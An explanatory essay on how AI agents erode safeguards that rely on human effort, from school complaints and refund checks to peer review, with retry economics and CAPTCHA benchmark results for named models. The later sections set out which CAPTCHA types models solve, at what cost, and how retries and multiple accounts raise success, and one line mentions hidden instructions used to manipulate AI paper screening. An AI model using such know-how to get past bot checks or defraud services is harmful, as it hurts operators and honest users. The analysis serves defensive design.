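# Safeguards that rely on the cost of human effort, and how they fare against AI agents

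## How does human effort protect an institution?

An effort-based safeguard is a rule, test or procedure that protects mainly because getting past it takes a person time, attention or patience. Many ordinary procedures work this way, though few people would call them safeguards. Examples include a twelve-page benefit form, a refund that requires a phone call, and a complaint that must be made in writing. Language models have greatly reduced that effort since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and institutions are now finding out how much they had relied on it.

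At Lakenham Primary School in Norwich, England, a teacher covered a child's verruca (a wart on the foot) with tape before a gymnastics lesson. The next morning the headteacher, Cassandra Williams, received a four-page formal complaint in which the child's mother accused the school of breaching human rights and listed the steps the family meant to take. Williams told Schools Week, for its article *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn*, that she spent hours on the complaint and found nothing of substance. In 2020 a parent who wanted to send such a letter would have had to look up the law, learn how to structure a formal complaint and draft four pages, which would have taken most people an evening. Many would have spoken to the teacher instead. Now a chatbot can write the letter in minutes, and the parent can send it to several agencies with a click, as James Bowen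 of the school leaders' union NAHT told the education magazine Tes.

The work of handling a complaint has not shrunk. School leaders in England must investigate a formal complaint however it was written. In *Did This Parent Hire a Lawyer?* (Prothero, 2025), Kenny Rodrequez, who runs a school district near Kansas City in the United States, says complaints that once took his staff 15 minutes can now take three to four hours, before any lawyer looks at them. That is one administrator's estimate, and he mostly infers the use of AI from a letter's style. But even a much smaller increase would matter to an office staffed to spend 15 minutes on each complaint.

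Friction is the time, trouble or money it takes to do something. Effort is the part of friction that takes people's own time. A filing fee is friction but not effort, so a chatbot can't remove it. Marginal cost is the time, trouble or money needed for one more attempt or submission, and it often matters more than what the first one took. Someone who has written one legal letter by hand still needs most of an evening to write the next, whereas someone with a chatbot needs only another prompt.

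An AI agent is a language-model system that can take steps by itself, such as browsing, filling in forms and sending messages. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use the term more widely and include today's consumer chatbots, since most of these can already search the web. The narrower sense is useful because it separates two stages of the same development. A chatbot saves the user the work of writing a letter, but the user still has to find the right portal, upload the file, remember the deadline and chase the reply. An agent can do those chores too. It could even watch for benefits its user has never heard of, leaving the user with little to do except agree to claim them.

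### Rationing, showing seriousness and deterring abuse

Effort does three different jobs, and they break in different ways.

It rations a scarce service. Where a service is free, something other than price has to keep demand near what the staff can handle, and the nuisance of applying often does it. Job applications are the everyday case. Applying used to be so tedious that most people applied for far fewer jobs than they should have, writes Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, and so an employer could advertise a post and reasonably consider everyone who answered. Charging applicants a fee would have had the same effect, but hardly anyone would accept it. The underlying model is simple: people submit a request when the benefit they expect exceeds what submitting costs them. Suppose a claim takes an evening that the claimant values at £30. Someone who expects to gain £20 stays at home.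 If the cost drops to £1, that person applies, with exactly the same entitlement as before. Individuals often depart from this model, because of stigma or plain dislike of forms, but Schmitz and colleagues note that it often describes whole populations well. (Economists call a burden an ordeal when it gives the applicant nothing and only screens.)

Human effort also shows that the sender is serious. A handwritten thank-you note contains very little information about the gift, but it pleases the recipient because somebody sat down and wrote it. This makes the note a costly signal, an act that tells others something about the sender because it would not be worth the effort for others to imitate. Such a signal can fail even if volume doesn't rise. If the same number of notes arrived next year but a machine had written half of them, recipients could no longer read much into any one note.

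Human effort also makes abuse unprofitable. A customer who wants a refund usually has to queue, explain and wait. Mowshowitz points out that this is annoying enough for the shop to assume that most requests are honest, so it doesn't have to spend money investigating them. Generous return policies, promotional offers and inboxes open to anyone rely on the same reasoning, which holds as long as every false claim takes some of the claimant's own time.

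One procedure may do all of this. Requiring complaints in writing kept the number of letters down, showed the head that a parent who had produced four pages was truly upset, and discouraged people who had no child at the school. Pierre Orbe, principal of DeWitt Clinton High School in New York City, had reason to doubt all three effects in the spring of 2025, when he received a litigious email about a new phone policy from someone claiming to be a parent. He estimated that he took about two weeks to answer every point, consulting several people in the district. A similar complaint followed in June. Prothero reports that the names matched nobody in the school's records and the senders never replied, so Orbe could not tell whether the complaints came from parents, students or somebody else, or whether one person had sent both.

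### Why nobody noticed the protection

A person who gives up on making a complaint leaves no record, so a complaints office can count only the letters it receives. Its figures show a modest, steady caseload, which is easy to mistake for the number of people who have something to complain about. The effort of writing a letter keeps that caseload down, but because the office didn't create this barrier, nobody there is responsible for checking that it still works.

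An essay published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, uses the manuscript book as its historical model. One book took a scribe about a year and required the skins of a herd of animals, so readers had little reason to ask whether a given book deserved their attention: "Scarcity was the gate." The question became pressing only after printing made books plentiful. In 1545 the bibliographer Conrad Gessner was complaining of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books", but the first journal editors did not begin to select and vouch for what they printed until 120 years later. Scarcity had also been a flawed filter, because it favored people with patrons and Latin, who were not always the people with something to say.

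In 2023, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions for a time. As far as the editors could tell, many people had pasted its detailed story guidelines into a chatbot and sent in the result. The effort of writing, rather than the guidelines, had kept the number of submissions manageable, since even a bad story took days to write. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* treats the episode as typical of systems that had relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit volume.

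Government services have the same gap on a larger scale. Among the services under the heaviest strain, Schmitz and colleagues find few limits on how long a submission may be or how many a person may send, and they conclude that such services owed their resilience to "friction rather than design". By contrast, a rule of one tax return per citizen per year is a hard limit that extra effort cannot overcome. Many services also budget on the assumption that only some of the people entitled to claim will do so, and the UK Department for Work and Pensions ties its benefit budgets to past take-up rates. If past take-up was low partly because the forms were hard, the budgets partly reflect that difficulty.

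In government, some of this protection is deliberate. The British policy writer Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, describes modern states as built around processes that are difficult to use, "often deliberately so", because the difficulty helps to ration demand. Schmitz and colleagues cite research that also finds some governments knowingly tolerate such burdens or maintain them on purpose. The protection is therefore more likely to be an unnoticed side effect at a magazine or a primary school than at a welfare ministry. Still, officials who know that a form puts people off may not know how many.

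### Mowshowitz's levels of friction

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter largely about AI, builds on the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that trivial inconveniences strongly affect what people do. Mowshowitz sorts activities by how hard they are in practice, and treats the law as only one source of difficulty.

| Level | What stands in the way | Examples from the essay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the thing is automatic, required or heavily subsidised | Software defaults |
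| 1 | Almost nothing: it is legal, common and advertised | Sports betting on a phone |
| 2 | Annoyance, though it is available and mostly safe | Filing a lawsuit |
| 3 | Illegality or real difficulty, with some risk of trouble | Building a house, where permission is very hard to get |
| 4 | Active attempts to stop or punish whoever does it | Murder |
| 5 | A worldwide effort at prevention | Terrorism, nuclear weapons |
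| 6 | Physics | Perpetual motion |

He presumes that less friction is better and would be glad to see AI take over most paperwork, except where the friction is "load bearing", meaning that something else depends on it. He gives five causes of such friction. Two concern abuse, where the activity is either harmful in itself or harmless in small amounts but ruinous when someone exploits it at scale. In another, the friction serves as a costly signal, and in another it rations a scarce resource or other people's time. These four correspond fairly directly to the three jobs above.

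The remaining cause is relative friction. When one option gets easier and the alternatives don't, people shift towards it, even if nobody intended to favour it. The school complaints may be an example. Mark Greatrex, who runs a group of English schools, told Schools Week that parents were choosing the formal process over a real conversation because it "looks professional". A formal letter used to take more work than a conversation, but with a chatbot it may well be less trouble than an awkward talk at the school gate, which is as hard as it ever was.

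Mowshowitz also argues that moving an activity to a different level can change its nature, as with lawsuits. Suing someone is at level 2 because it is legal but slow and expensive. Everyone knows this, so most threats to sue are empty and many legal rights go unenforced. If AI did the filing and lawsuits fell to level 1, there would be more of them. More importantly, threats would become credible, so a person could gain from making one without ever going to court, and people would have to start following rules that nobody had bothered to enforce. Defendants would have AI too, but he thinks this would help them only partly.

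He adds that people are slow to exploit a barrier that has dropped, but that norms then shift quickly. If he is right, seeing few problems in the first year after a barrier disappears is weak evidence that it was unnecessary. The scale has no units, so it can suggest that an activity will grow or change its character when it moves from level 2 to level 1, but it can't show by how much, or how far the effort required must fall before an institution is in trouble.

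### Narayanan's fifty frictions

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has collected evidence, whereas Mowshowitz argues from examples. *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 types of interaction that AI has made nearly effortless, so recipients may be unable to keep up. The largest group, communication and outreach, has 16 types, including cold emails, letters to politicians and grant proposals. Professional and business services have nine, among them patent filings and insurance claims, and platforms and marketplaces have eight, including dating messages. Civic participation, education and creative competitions have five each. The last two, under trust and safety, are fake grassroots campaigns and fake tips to whistleblower lines.

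Under each type, he ranks the evidence by importance, relevance and persuasiveness combined. Three stars mark a lead exhibit, which should have a named institution, a checkable number and a source at or near first hand. Two stars mark solid corroboration, and one star marks background that is real but thin, old or second-hand. A warning sign marks claims that are unverified, disputed or made by someone with a stake in them. The evidence runs to August 2026, and he adds a note wherever the newest item for a type is older.

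The entry on cold emails illustrates the method. The top item, with three stars, is a finding by researchers at Columbia University and their collaborators that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025. A two-star item reports that a Californian cybersecurity firm cut the time for drafting a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds, a twentyfold reduction. A blog post near the bottom predicts the "practical extinction" of cold email by 2027. Narayanan flags it because none of its figures can be traced to an original source, and he complains that serious writers still repeat the prediction.

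Even good evidence in such a list can support a slightly different claim. The 51% figure describes how spammers write, but it doesn't establish whether more spam arrived or whether more of it got past the filters. Because Narayanan looked for interactions in which a friction had fallen, his list cannot show how often a friction fell with little effect. Most of its fifty types involve someone sending material that another person has to read, watch or listen to. The list has no separate entries for CAPTCHAs, rate limits or the refusals of AI models, where a machine does the checking.

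### Honest users and adversaries

While other heads worried about four-page letters, Carolyn Ellis-Gage was pleased to receive some. She leads Parkside School, a special school in Norwich where many parents have very low literacy. She told Schools Week that these parents had often been unable to follow a complaints procedure or set out a concern clearly, and that AI had given them a way to voice what was wrong. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* makes a similar point about vulnerable people, and adds that clearer complaints help the agency too. For these complainants, the effort of writing had tested their literacy rather than how serious they were.

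The drop in effort also helps people who want to cheat. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* compares a citizen who uses AI to help her tell a legislator about her own experience with a lobbyist who uses it to generate many letters and pass them off as the views of separate people. Because rich people could always hire someone to write for them, the essay welcomes the first use and condemns the second, distinguishing them by who gains power. That moral judgement seems right, but it is of limited use to the clerk who opens the letters, since both kinds may be fluent, polite and about the same length.

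Schmitz and colleagues found mostly ordinary people acting in good faith, along with some who lied for personal gain and a few organised campaigns. They also describe cases that are harder to classify. A vexatious litigant files one meritless claim after another, each of which the law allows, until together they overwhelm the court. Filing took enough effort to keep such litigants rare, so courts could deal with them one by one. Claims companies, which existed long before chatbots, submit templated requests in bulk, for example over delayed flights, and keep a share of whatever the customer wins.

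Where effort serves to ration a service, honest users alone can overwhelm it by asking for what they are entitled to, whereas effort that deters abuse fails only if someone sets out to abuse the service. An identity check might therefore have spared Orbe his two weeks in New York, but it would not have helped Williams in Norwich, whose complainant really was the child's mother.

Nearly all the school leaders who spoke to Schools Week said that complaints written with AI had not been upheld. But they were describing complaints against their own schools, and without a matching figure for letters that parents wrote unaided, we can tell little from their remark about whether AI makes complaints worse or just longer. In any case, Andrew Manna, a lawyer for American schools, told Prothero that those schools must process an AI-written complaint like any other.

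*‘Please complain in your own words’ rather than relying on AI* (Pye, 2026) describes guidance that encourages patients of family doctors in England to write complaints in their own words. The guidance began with Gloucestershire's local medical committee, and other committees have since adapted it. The doctors accept that a chatbot can help people organise their thoughts, but they worry that it also adds untrue details and irrelevant laws, so the practice has to ring the patient to find out what happened and takes longer to answer. The advice is sensible for patients who write easily, but those who don't may decide not to complain, and someone with an invented grievance can ignore it.

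## When does cheap retrying defeat a safeguard?

Suppose that each try at getting past a safeguard succeeds with probability p and costs c, and that a success is worth V. If the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. A success takes 1/p tries on average, so if each try costs c, the expected cost of a success is c/p.

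Suppose a shop pays out on 1% of false refund claims (the figures here are invented). A person who puts $5 worth of time into each attempt spends an average of $500 per refund. Few items in the shop are worth that much, so the shop can let anyone make a claim. An AI agent that makes the same attempt for $0.05 spends an average of $5 per refund. The staff still reject 99% of false claims, but on a $50 item the claimant now gains $45 per refund instead of losing $450.

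Trying pays when a success is worth more than it costs on average, or V > c/p. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), which models attackers and defenders, has an equivalent condition that attacks stop paying once the chance of blocking one exceeds 1 − c/V. For the $50 item, the shop has to block more than 90% of attempts if each costs $5, and more than 99.9% if each costs $0.05. When attempts become a hundred times cheaper, a check has to let through a hundredth of the share it did before to keep the average cost of a success the same.

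An unreliable agent can still be a problem. Many successful attack tools, such as phishing kits, worked badly at first but still made money at scale, according to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). An agent that fails 99 times in 100 would be too unreliable to demonstrate as a product, but it may be good enough for refund fraud.

The test assumes that attackers weigh costs against gains, but some barely do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the example of a state preparing to disrupt another country's financial system. Raising the cost of an attack deters attackers who want profit, but not a state like this. A payment network has to consider such attackers, though a shop can ignore them.

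### Limits, detection and penalties

Easy retrying is of little use to an attacker when there is a hard limit on tries. With a limit of k tries, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or about 3% when p is 1% and k is 3. This chance does not depend on the cost c, so it is the same for a human, an agent or a group of agents. But the limit has to apply to something the attacker cannot multiply. An operator with 100 accounts and three tries on each has 300 tries, which brings the chance of success back to 95%.

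A limit can also improve what people submit. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the repository where many scientists post their papers, began limiting each submitter to two submissions a month. The journal The Accounting Review allows an author eight new submissions in any 24 months. An author with three papers and only two submissions available has to leave one out, presumably the weakest. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) makes this argument and points out that the platform need not judge quality, detect AI or charge a fee for the limit to work. However, authors must know which of their papers is weakest, and the limit does nothing about an author whose papers are all bad.

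Detection works differently. Suppose that the defender catches each failed try with probability d and that this ends the attack. A try can then succeed, with probability p, or fail and give the attacker away, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. Unnoticed failures only prolong the contest, so the chance of eventual success depends on the other two outcomes:

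p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each try has a 1% chance of success (p) and the defender catches 10% of failures (d), the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being caught, however little effort each try takes. The attack lasts about nine tries on average. If the defender catches only 1% of failures, the attacker's chance rises to 50%, so detection gives little protection unless it is several times more likely than success.

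In practice detection rarely ends an attack for good. A fraudster who loses one account opens another, and detection becomes one more expense. Let F be what the attacker loses each time, whether a fine or the price of a new account, and let f be a fee on every try. An attacker who keeps going then pays, for each success,

(c + f + (1 − p)dF) / p

The table applies these terms to the refund example, with p at 1%.

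| What stands in the way | Human, $5 a try | Agent, $0.05 a try |
|---|---|---|
| Only the check itself | $500 per success | $5 per success |
| A $1 fee on every try | $600 per success | $105 per success |
| A $50 penalty, with one failure in ten detected | $995 per success | $500 per success |
| A hard limit of three tries | 3% chance of success | 3% chance of success |
| One failure in ten detected, which ends the attack | 9% chance of eventual success | 9% chance of eventual success |

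The $50 penalty gives the agent the same incentive the human had before. A $4.95 fee on every claim would do the same, but honest customers would pay it too. If 10% of honest claims fail, and the shop wrongly penalises one in ten of those failures, the penalty costs honest customers an average of $0.50 a claim. That is much less than the fee, but it falls entirely on one customer in a hundred, who loses $50 despite having done nothing wrong.

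Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outside researchers to report security flaws, have tried several of these measures since AI made reports easy to write. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes the rules at three platforms. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn a payment. Cantina takes a deposit with each report, refunds it if the report was wrong but made in good faith, and keeps it if the report was spam. Bugcrowd, whose queue grew by 334% in three weeks, announced permanent bans for people who submit reports in bulk.

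These rules may deter spammers, but they don't stop criminals, who exploit flaws without reporting them. In the main calibration of Oyama and colleagues' model, tighter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9, and criminals reach more of the flaws first. If reports cost the company nothing to process, the tighter rules raise its bill for breaches and bounties by 9%. They save it money only when reports are expensive enough to process. The numbers depend on the calibration, but any company that deters one kind of abuser by making reporting harder may lose honest people who were protecting it from another.

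### When a second try gains nothing

All of these formulas assume that each try has an independent chance of success. Two benefit offices might each approve 1% of ineligible claims, one because its clerks make random mistakes and the other because its software has a bug that approves anyone with an apostrophe in their surname. An auditor who sends each office one ineligible claim per person would find the same error rate at both. But an ineligible claimant who sends the same claim 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one approval at the first office and a 1% chance at the second, because the software gives the same answer every time.

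The second office is safe only against an agent that repeats the same attempt. An agent can also change the surname, the wording or the documents until something works, and from then on p is close to 100%. This search is shorter if the office explains its rejections. So it matters whether the defender's mistakes are random, and whether an attacker can discover the ones that aren't. Success rates that differ between targets cause a related error, which matters for the refusals of AI models.

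Peer review, in which scientists check each other's papers before publication, is somewhat vulnerable to retrying because reviewers make errors. In the model behind *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), the correlation between a single full review and the quality of the paper is only about 0.54. An author whose paper fails at one journal can send it to another, where new reviewers will make new errors. Some journals, including PLOS Biology, offer to pass the first reviews on with the paper (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026, *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*). A record that follows the applicant makes the next try less independent of the last, and it adds very little work for honest applicants.

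### When checking costs more than writing

An institution can also fail because its staff run out of time, even if they approve nothing they should have refused. For example, an office might be able to handle 100 cases a day, one at a time. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average case in the simplest queueing model spends 1/(100 − a) days in the office, where a is the number of arrivals a day.

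Going from 50 arrivals a day to 60 adds less than three minutes to the average time a case spends in the office, assuming an eight-hour day. At 90 arrivals, a case takes a tenth of a working day on average, and about nine cases are in the office at any moment. At 99, ten per cent more, a case takes a full day, ten times as long, and there are 99 cases in the office. At 110 there is no stable average, because the backlog grows by 10 cases every day. After a year of 250 working days, the backlog is 2,500 cases and a new case waits five weeks. An office can therefore absorb a long rise in demand with little added delay, then slow down sharply as demand nears its capacity.

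Long waits used to be partly self-correcting, because people who heard about the queue didn't bother to join it. But an agent can wait five weeks without burdening anyone except the office.

The time each case takes matters as much as the number of cases. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, defines the load on reviewers as volume multiplied by the time each item needs, and careful review is possible only while that load stays within capacity. If the average case takes twice as long, 55 arrivals a day overload the office just as 110 did. The American school district where the time spent on a complaint rose from 15 minutes to three hours or more would struggle even if no additional parent complained.

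Naito also calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth does more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before the overload. These results assume that growth keeps compounding, as it may where anyone can submit as much as they like, such as with scientific papers. If each person can claim a benefit only once, the number of claims can't exceed the number of people entitled to it, so a single large increase in staff might be enough.

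Overload, even from honest applications, can also make cheating easier. Researchers in Bergstrom and Gross's model submit to a top journal when the chance of acceptance times the reward exceeds the cost, the same condition as pV > c. More submissions force editors to overwork their good reviewers or turn to worse ones, which makes reviews less accurate. This gives weak papers a better chance, which attracts more of them. In the retry formula, p therefore rises with the total number of tries, including other people's. Patent offices provide some evidence that overload weakens review. Naito cites research finding that examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, which are on average less valid.

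Filters such as peer review were set up when producing a paper took a lot of effort. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that they lose their ability to separate good papers from bad when papers become easy to produce but not easy to check. Article submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, while those to Springer Nature rose by more than 30%. On one large submission system, the share of invited reviewers who agree to review fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, though much of that fall predates ChatGPT. Achim (2026), who collects these figures in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cautions that a lower share need not mean fewer reviews, since the pool of reviewers may have grown.

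### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The machine's cost falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result is good, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, but it may take years to learn whether an investment was good.

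On this account, handing a task to agents is safe only if they cost less than a worker and somebody can also afford to check what they did. The number of tasks that meet the first condition grows faster than the number that meet the second, which leaves tasks that agents do for almost nothing but nobody can afford to check. Firms hand these over anyway, because much of the harm falls on others. The shortage of verification then limits how much of the agents' output is worth having. Catalini and colleagues add that this shortage may get worse, since people learn to check work by doing the work themselves, and the junior jobs in which they learn are the easiest to automate.

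This theory has little measurement behind it, and its main result assumes that verification requires human time. The paper makes an exception for "easy verification", where checking takes much less effort than producing, as with mathematical proofs, but few complaints or grant applications are so much easier to check than to write. A school or benefits office is also in one respect worse off than the firms in the model, because a firm chooses how much agent output to buy, while a school has to read whatever parents send.

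Achim turns the argument into a formal model of peer review whose result does not depend on the volume of submissions. Ambitious papers used to be hard to produce, so an editor could take ambition as a rough sign of a strong researcher. As papers become easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate that ambition. The editor then has to use reviewers' time less productively to keep the two groups apart, or give up trying. Reviewers, who are volunteers, see less point in the work and offer fewer hours. Past some level of technology, the amount of verified knowledge stops rising and may fall, even with the same number of researchers and an editor who makes no mistakes. This harm would not occur if the editor could see quality directly. In this model, a quick and reliable way to tell good papers from bad ones would therefore help more than reducing submissions.

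### How far AI checking restores the balance

If AI has made writing take less human effort, it could do the same for checking. According to Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, when a person still has to review the AI's output, AI saves effort only if reviewing it and later fixing any missed errors take less human time than doing the job by hand. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour of review plus a 15% chance of more than two hours of rework, for an average of 51 minutes.

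With that 15% saving, the office with 110 arrivals a day would have to send at least 61% of its cases through the AI route to stop the backlog from growing. At 118 arrivals, even sending all of them would not be enough. A system that cut human time by 90% would let the same staff handle 1,000 cases a day. But in the refund example the cost of a try fell by 99%, so the number of tries could grow a hundredfold at the same total cost.

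Even where AI saves time on average, it can make the queue slower, because an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, this happens unless the manual office was already more than about 76% busy. Reviewers also respond to a queue by checking less, because every minute spent on one draft delays the others. When risky drafts become more common in the model, the best policy is to raise the risk level below which drafts go through unread, from about 11% to 33%, so scrutiny falls as the drafts get worse.

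An institution could instead let AI make the decision alone, which removes the limit on human time. The strength of the safeguard then depends on how the checker fails. Suppose the shop adds a second check that also lets through 1% of false claims. If the two checks err independently, only 0.01% of false claims get past both, and a success costs the agent $500 again. If they have the same blind spots, any false claim that gets past the first also gets past the second, and the cost stays at $5. Catalini and colleagues expect AI checkers to share blind spots with the systems they check, and so to create false confidence. A fraudster with access to the model the shop uses could also rehearse in private until a claim passes, without using up any real tries.

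Many quick checks can be accurate together if their errors are independent. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes that twenty scientists each sort a short summary of every paper before any full review begins. In its simulations, the system accepts about 90% of papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%, even if these quick sorts are twice as noisy as a full review. The scientists' errors average out as long as they make different mistakes, but twenty runs of one AI model might repeat the same ones.

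Early evidence on AI screening is fairly encouraging. *The Price of Submission* (2026) reviews two evaluations of language models in economics and finance. Both found that the models could separate stronger papers from weaker ones, but their results differ on whether an author's name or affiliation affects the model's judgement. The second found that hidden instructions meant to manipulate a paper's score had little effect, but still concluded that expert judgement was needed. The review concludes that AI screening should have a limited role for now.

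Naito objects that an AI verifier needs verifying too, and that a person who approves its output without doing so has certified something nobody reviewed. Random sampling weakens this objection, because staff can check the sample by hand and the sample size needed to estimate an error rate hardly grows with the number of cases. Sampling is much worse at catching a trick that somebody has just discovered and is now using everywhere.

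### Four questions to put to any safeguard

1. What does a retry cost? The relevant figure is the cost of the next attempt, divided by the chance that it works. If that is less than the prize, the safeguard is relying on nobody having done the sum. It also matters whether a second try gets a fresh chance or the same answer.

2. Is there a hard limit? If there is, look at what it counts. One claim per verified person is a limit on people, but three tries per account may limit only those who don't know how to open another.

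3. Is failure punished? A rejected refund claim usually costs the claimant nothing beyond the attempt itself. Where there is a penalty, its strength depends on how often the defender detects abuse, and its fairness on how often honest people pay it by mistake.

4. Who pays for checking? If the receiver pays, as schools do with complaints, volume can overwhelm it even when every sender is honest.

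## Do CAPTCHAs still keep automated visitors out?

A CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart) is a test that a website uses to decide whether a visitor is a person or a program. Software sets and marks the test, so checking costs the site almost nothing. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes the premise as economic. The task had to be easy for a person and expensive for software, so that anyone registering accounts or scraping pages at machine speed would pay every time.

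The first CAPTCHAs, in the early 2000s, showed distorted letters that people could read but the software of the time could not. As software improved, sites began asking visitors to pick the squares of a photograph that contained a traffic light. Later puzzles had visitors drag a slider into place or click icons in a given order. Many newer systems show most visitors no puzzle at all. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visitor's behavior, and the site decides what to do about a low score. Its competitors hCaptcha and Cloudflare's Turnstile can also assess visitors in the background.

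### The price of a solved puzzle

Attackers could send each CAPTCHA to a service that paid people to solve it, so they never needed software that could. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites prices of 0.5 to 2 cents a puzzle for these services, whose workers get 80% to 90% right at the first attempt and answer within seconds or tens of seconds. If the customer also pays for wrong answers, each correct answer costs about 0.6 to 2.5 cents.

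At that price, a CAPTCHA stops only abuse that earns very little per attempt. It makes comment spam unprofitable when each comment earns a hundredth of a cent, but it barely reduces the profit from opening accounts to collect a $5 sign-up bonus.

Wang and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI models can do the same work, and at what cost. They gave 378 puzzles of 18 types to seven models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the picture and the instruction and had to return an answer. With only the instructions written for human visitors, the models solved an average of 42% at the first attempt. Clearer instructions raised this by about one percentage point.

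The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The models averaged more than 40% success on eleven types, which Wang and colleagues call broken. These include picking out an animal, matching objects and following a path. Sites usually allow a few tries, each with a new puzzle, so a 40% chance of success per try becomes 78% over three tries, and 60% becomes 94%. Wang and colleagues calculate that each success on the broken types by GPT-5, the best performer, cost less than 10 cents and took tens of seconds. The models averaged about 30% on a twelfth type, clicking on geometric shapes, but Wang and colleagues count it as effectively broken because better instructions helped.

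On the other six types, the models averaged below 20%, and each success with GPT-5 cost roughly ten to a hundred times as much. These puzzles ask the visitor to add up dice, place a dot at the end of a path, find the largest region, click icons in order, match a rotation, or select every patch that contains part of an object. GPT-5 often described the solution correctly and then clicked in the wrong place. In one puzzle, it described following a car's route to the end but put the dot more than 700 pixels away. In another, it added up the dice to 92 when the answer was 69.

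These figures do not show that AI is cheaper than human solvers. "Less than 10 cents" is only an upper limit, so AI may solve some broken types for much less, but human services charge at most 2 cents. Human solvers have an even greater advantage on the hard types. An attacker whose model can't count dice can pass the puzzle to a worker, and some solving services already combine AI with human labour. Since attackers can use whichever solver is cheapest, a puzzle that defeats AI raises their costs only up to the price of a human answer. AI may make more difference to people who would never have looked for a solving service, because an agent can now get past an image grid during another task.

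Wang and colleagues also redesigned one of the broken types. Instead of choosing the squares that contain a certain animal, the visitor has to click within 15 pixels of each of its visible eyes. The success rates of GPT-5 and both versions of GPT-5.1 fell from above 95% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 23%, which gives it a 55% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. Wang and colleagues argue that people will find the new task easy because pointing at eyes comes naturally. That is plausible for most people, but someone whose hands shake may struggle to click that precisely.

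The hard types also may not stay hard for long. The paper attributes their difficulty to structural limits in how models connect what they see to exact positions. GPT-5 first scored zero on a rotation puzzle and a dice puzzle, but when it could remember its earlier failures within a session, it solved the rotation puzzle in two of five sessions and the dice puzzle in one. Five sessions are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that the model can sometimes solve these puzzles. The tests also left out purpose-built solvers such as Halligan, which had already done well against widely used CAPTCHAs.

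### Agents on a working page

Wang and colleagues took their puzzles from Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark on which the best agent solved 40% and people solved 93.3%. Roundtable, the bot-detection company that published *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, tested three 2025 models on the image puzzles of Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. In March 2026, ReCAP-32B, an open model trained specifically for CAPTCHAs, reached 84.2%. The test set-ups differed, so these results don't form one trend. ReCAP-32B is a particular concern for websites because an attacker can run an open model privately, where no AI company can see and block the requests.

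The most detailed test of agents, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026), gave eight models ten types of puzzle on simulated web pages. The agent had to find the puzzle on the page, click or drag, watch what changed, and submit an answer. Clean pages contained only the puzzle, while others surrounded it with irrelevant or misleading content. Eight of the ten types also had a stricter version, which accepted a correct answer only if the record of the agent's actions was consistent with actually solving the puzzle. The table gives the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer on clean pages, rounded to whole percentages.

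| Puzzle | Clean page | Cluttered page | Actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type out distorted text | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Drag a slider into place | 98% | 84% | 10% |
| Click pictures in order | 97% | 84% | 9% |
| Fit a jigsaw piece | 98% | 82% | 30% |
| Logic and arithmetic | 96% | 95% | not tested |
| Select images of one category | 98% | 86% | 21% |
| Find the missing patch | 98% | 76% | 40% |
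| Click icons in order | 56% | 38% | 20% |
| Restore scrambled tiles | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Rearrange a board | 63% | 48% | 60% |
| Average | 90% | 79% | 24% |

Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, no longer protects against models like these. Five of the eight read it correctly at least 98% of the time on clean pages. Clutter lowered most models' scores, including Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which fell from 74% to 66%, but GPT-5.4 averaged 70% on both clean and cluttered pages. The weakest model, Qwen-Max, solved only 9% even on clean pages, so an attacker would still need to choose a capable model.

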